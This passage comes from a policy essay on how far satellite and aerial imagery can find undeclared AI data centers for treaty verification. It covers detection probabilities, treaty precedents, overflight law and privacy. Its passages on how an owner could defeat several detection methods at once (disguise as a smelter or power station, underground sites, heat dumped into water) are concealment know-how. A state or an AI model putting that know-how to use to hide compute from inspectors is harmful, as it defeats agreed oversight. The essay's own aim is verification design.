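| Chance of a site before the search | After an empty search, d = 30% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 15% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% | 1% |

People will disagree about p. *Additional research for Plan A*, which accompanies AI 2040, a scenario about the future of AI, reports that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. But people with different values of p can still agree on how much an empty search should change their odds of a hidden site, because it multiplies those odds by 1 − d whatever p is. At d = 90%, they should all divide their odds by ten.

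Estimating d is harder. It includes the share of the territory that the searchers examined, so if they covered 80% of a country and would recognize 90% of the sites in that area, d is 72%. It also depends on how they handled doubtful cases. If 50 suspicious buildings remain unexplained, the search can't yet be counted as finding nothing. No public test has involved a data center that a government was trying to hide, so any estimate of d for an owner determined to hide a site is a judgment.

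A single value of d can also obscure where the remaining risk lies. Suppose the 20% is split evenly between a site in the open, which the search would find 95% of the time, and a site underground, which it would find 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden site is 8.6%, and 93% of that chance comes from the underground case. Photographing the same open ground again would achieve little, so the next search should focus on old mines, tunnel entrances and riverbanks.

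A search can also miss a site because of its timing. A large training run might last four months. If searchers survey a country once a year and can recognize the site only while it is running, two-thirds of such runs would start and finish between surveys. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what AI treaties can learn from arms control, argues that discovering a forbidden run after the owner has trained and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning. For a treaty, then, d should be the chance of finding the site in time to act.

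### One disguise against several methods

Searchers rarely rely on images alone. If their methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss a site is the product of the separate chances:

1 − d = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃)

Suppose images would find a certain site 70% of the time, electricity records 50% and informants 40%. If the methods fail independently, all three would miss the site only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6), so d, the chance that at least one finds it, is 91%. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

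But one disguise can defeat several methods. If the owner puts the computers inside a working aluminum smelter, the images show a smelter and the electricity records show the steady demand expected of one. If the disguise defeats both methods completely, only the informants could reveal the site, and d falls from 91% to 40%. Starting from a p of 20%, an empty search would then leave a 13% chance of a hidden site, compared with 2.2% if the methods were independent. Koopmanschap and Barten call images and power monitoring independent because a building that looks normal may still draw an abnormal amount of power. That reasoning applies to a data center disguised as an office, but not to one disguised as heavy industry.

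Putting the data center in a power station could defeat even more methods, because the electricity never reaches the public grid and the station's own outfall can carry away the heat. Wasil and colleagues list hiding a data center's power use in a power plant and pumping its heat into water as ways to evade separate methods, but a single location could allow both. Military sites offer similar cover. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

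Some other technical methods are weak against a careful owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, and the owner can cut the cluster off from the internet. Vibration and sound sensors might detect pumps and fans underground, but someone has to place them near the site, so they can only be used to check a site that is already suspected.

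Concealment that makes a data center harder to observe from above can also make it more likely that someone reveals it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that hiding a data center underground, underwater or in another kind of facility would probably take more accomplices than building it openly, and each accomplice might talk. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 0.5% chance of revealing a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 76%, compared with 22% for 50 people. A government could reduce this risk by choosing a small, loyal group and watching its members closely, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people such projects need.

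### What a found site does not reveal

Finding a data center shows where it is and roughly how much power it could use, but not what it is used for. Chips running at the same power give off the same heat whether they are training an AI model or simulating the weather.

Sometimes the owner's explanation is easier to test than the images. According to Baker and colleagues, if the owner claims to be mining cryptocurrency, an inspector can ask for the results, which software can check quickly and with near certainty. They also suggest asking whether a claim makes sense for the owner. For example, a big AI company that said it was spending $1 billion on weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

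Images are also a poor way to tell whether a data center is training a model or serving users. A training run tends to use steady power for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls over the day, so repeated thermal images might show a daily cycle only when the data center is serving users. But fan speeds and weather easily hide changes in load, and an owner can fill the quiet hours with other work. Even power meters inside the building may not be enough, since Baker and colleagues think such measurements are too coarse to verify a rule against a particular kind of AI work, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could make them misleading.

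Scher and Thiergart prefer to change what the hardware can do. For example, operators could divide the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Checking this would require inspectors inside the building.

An image is even less able to show whether a program hosts a mind. There is no agreed test for experience in software, even with full access to the code. If the analyst knows which chips a site uses, its heat limits how much computation it can do, and therefore how many minds it could run. A 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. It could run at most 20,000 minds at normal speed if each needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 20 if each needed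 10¹⁸. The true requirement is unknown, and the site could produce the same heat without running any minds.

### Imagery in treaty proposals

Most treaty proposals give overhead images a supporting role. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which six include satellites and five include aircraft, but the proposals focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says it is possible to verify rules on data centers within a few years, using purpose-built hardware inside the data centers and a jointly verified data center for sensitive checks. An undeclared data center would have none of that hardware.

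Thermal cameras detect warm surfaces, so a data center's owner can evade them by sending the heat into deep water. Wasil and colleagues include this in their list of evasions, but they are still the most optimistic about searching from above. They call infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because heat is hard to mask, which is too hopeful. Their practical model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's more modest use of satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections.

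In such a system, images help inspectors decide where to go. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, would limit an on-site inspection to 1,000 km², so somebody would first have to narrow the search to an area that size. Wasil and colleagues suggest that customs and financial records could help. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared data centers could hold, searchers would have reason to raise p for that region and buy sharp images of it. Inspectors could then demand entry at short notice, as the treaty banning chemical weapons allows.

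Baker and colleagues classify satellite and aerial images as supplementary evidence because an owner can evade them, but would use them to choose suspect sites for inspection. They would rely mainly on six other kinds: security features in chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Scher and Thiergart would rely on images least. They would instead track chips from the factories that make them, of which there are fewer than 20, partly because a search for data centers would catch many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Tracking chips would also make searching easier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to look for hidden sites only once, when the treaty began. They would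 still have to find chips that owners had already hidden.

The limits in these proposals show why imagery can't do more. This table converts limits on computing speed to H100-equivalents, assuming 8-bit arithmetic:

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 16 | No limit on speed |
| *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues | About 50 | About 5,000 |
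| Anthony Aguirre | About 500 | About 50,000 |

Only Aguirre's ban starts at a size that satellites can be expected to find. MIRI's proposal, described in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), would require registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kW. A single rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 11 times the computing capacity allowed without registration and could sit in a back room.

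The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large computing facilities are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which is true as long as dangerous AI needs large facilities. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken roughly 1,000 in 2024. Satellites can find a facility with 10,000 H100s, but probably not one with 1,000.

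### Who may look from above

Satellites can pass over any country without its permission because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to use and lets none claim it as territory. A foreign government's aircraft or drone needs consent, because under the Chicago Convention of 1944 each country has complete sovereignty over the air above it. A search by aircraft is therefore hardest to arrange in the countries most likely to be hiding something.

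Arms-control treaties have protected satellite monitoring. In their 1972 treaty on missile defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the monitoring tools, such as satellites, that a state uses without the other side's help. They also promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede this monitoring. Later treaties repeated these promises. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar commitment for AI.

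The promise included an exception that let both sides keep their existing construction practices. In an AI treaty, the same exception would protect Amazon's buildings without visible cooling equipment and China's indoor substations, but a new roof over a row of chillers might count as concealment. A similar dispute arose in the 1970s, when the United States put shelters over missile silos while upgrading them. The Soviet Union objected, and the Americans reduced the shelters' size by about half.

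A treaty can also require a state to reveal equipment. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed one side to ask the other to open the roofs of certain mobile-missile shelters within six hours and display the missiles to satellites. A data center treaty could require an owner to uncover cooling equipment on request. Such arms-control rules are precedents, but they no longer bind the United States and Russia, whose last agreement limiting nuclear weapons has expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

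The Open Skies Treaty created an exception to the rule on aircraft. From 2002 its members, eventually 34, could fly unarmed observation planes over one another's entire territory at about three days' notice. They carried out more than 1,500 flights and could obtain copies of one another's images. The treaty allowed photographs at 30 cm resolution and infrared images at 50 cm. Those infrared images would be seven times sharper than HotSat's, enough to show which chillers in a row were warm.

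The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty still operates among the remaining members, mostly in Europe, but China never joined, so it gives no access to the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for AI. A new version could be valuable for checking suspect sites, but if it kept the treaty's three days' notice, operators would have time to switch off the computers and let the chillers cool.

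Governments can also limit the images that companies sell. American satellite operators need a license, and the US government can restrict what they collect or distribute. Until 2020, US rules kept American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than 2 meters. At 2 meters per pixel, a chiller 12 meters long would be six pixels long and about one pixel wide. Governments can instead buy exclusive rights to images, as the United States did in 2001 with one company's pictures of Afghanistan during the war there. A private group using commercial images should count any blurred or missing area as unsearched, which lowers d.

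### Objections to routine observation

Monitoring AI sites could expose military and commercial secrets. Daley warns that a rival could combine satellite images with data on power use, hiring and supplies to work out how quickly a country could expand its computing, and could reanalyze stored data later with better AI. A map that also showed which substations served which sites would help a saboteur.

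Photographs of the outside of a building reveal much less than an inspector's visit, and satellites already take them without a treaty. The additional records collected under a treaty would pose the greater risk. Daley proposes letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept, but acknowledges that no such safeguard can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

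Dow Chemical raised a similar objection in court. In the late 1970s it refused an inspection of one of its plants, and the US Environmental Protection Agency hired a plane to photograph the site. Dow argued that this was an illegal search. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1986, but said that using highly sophisticated equipment not available to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant. High-resolution satellite images have since become commercially available, which weakens that objection for industrial sites in the United States.

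Homes have stronger protection. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house where they suspected someone was growing cannabis under hot lamps. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore program that used planes to record people's movements across the city. A search for 10 MW sites can avoid most of these legal problems, because it needs pictures of large buildings and their cooling equipment, taken days or weeks apart. A search for 20 kW clusters would have to include houses and shops, since a cluster that small could be in either. Searching for small clusters from overhead would invade privacy the most and be the least likely to find anything, which is a good reason to leave them to chip tracking.

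Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could concentrate information and power. Their safeguards include limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Overhead images can be less one-sided than other kinds of monitoring because people outside government can use them. In Memphis, aerial photographs gave residents evidence about gas turbines that neither the company nor county officials had provided. A treaty body could publish its coarser images so that the public could use them, and restrict the sharpest ones to inspectors.

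Even when everyone accepts a search's results, governments must still decide how much doubt to tolerate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they would confuse an explosion with an earthquake, but that didn't determine the right number of inspections. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Similarly, one government might accept a 2.4% chance of a hidden data center, while another might demand inspections that its rival would regard as spying.
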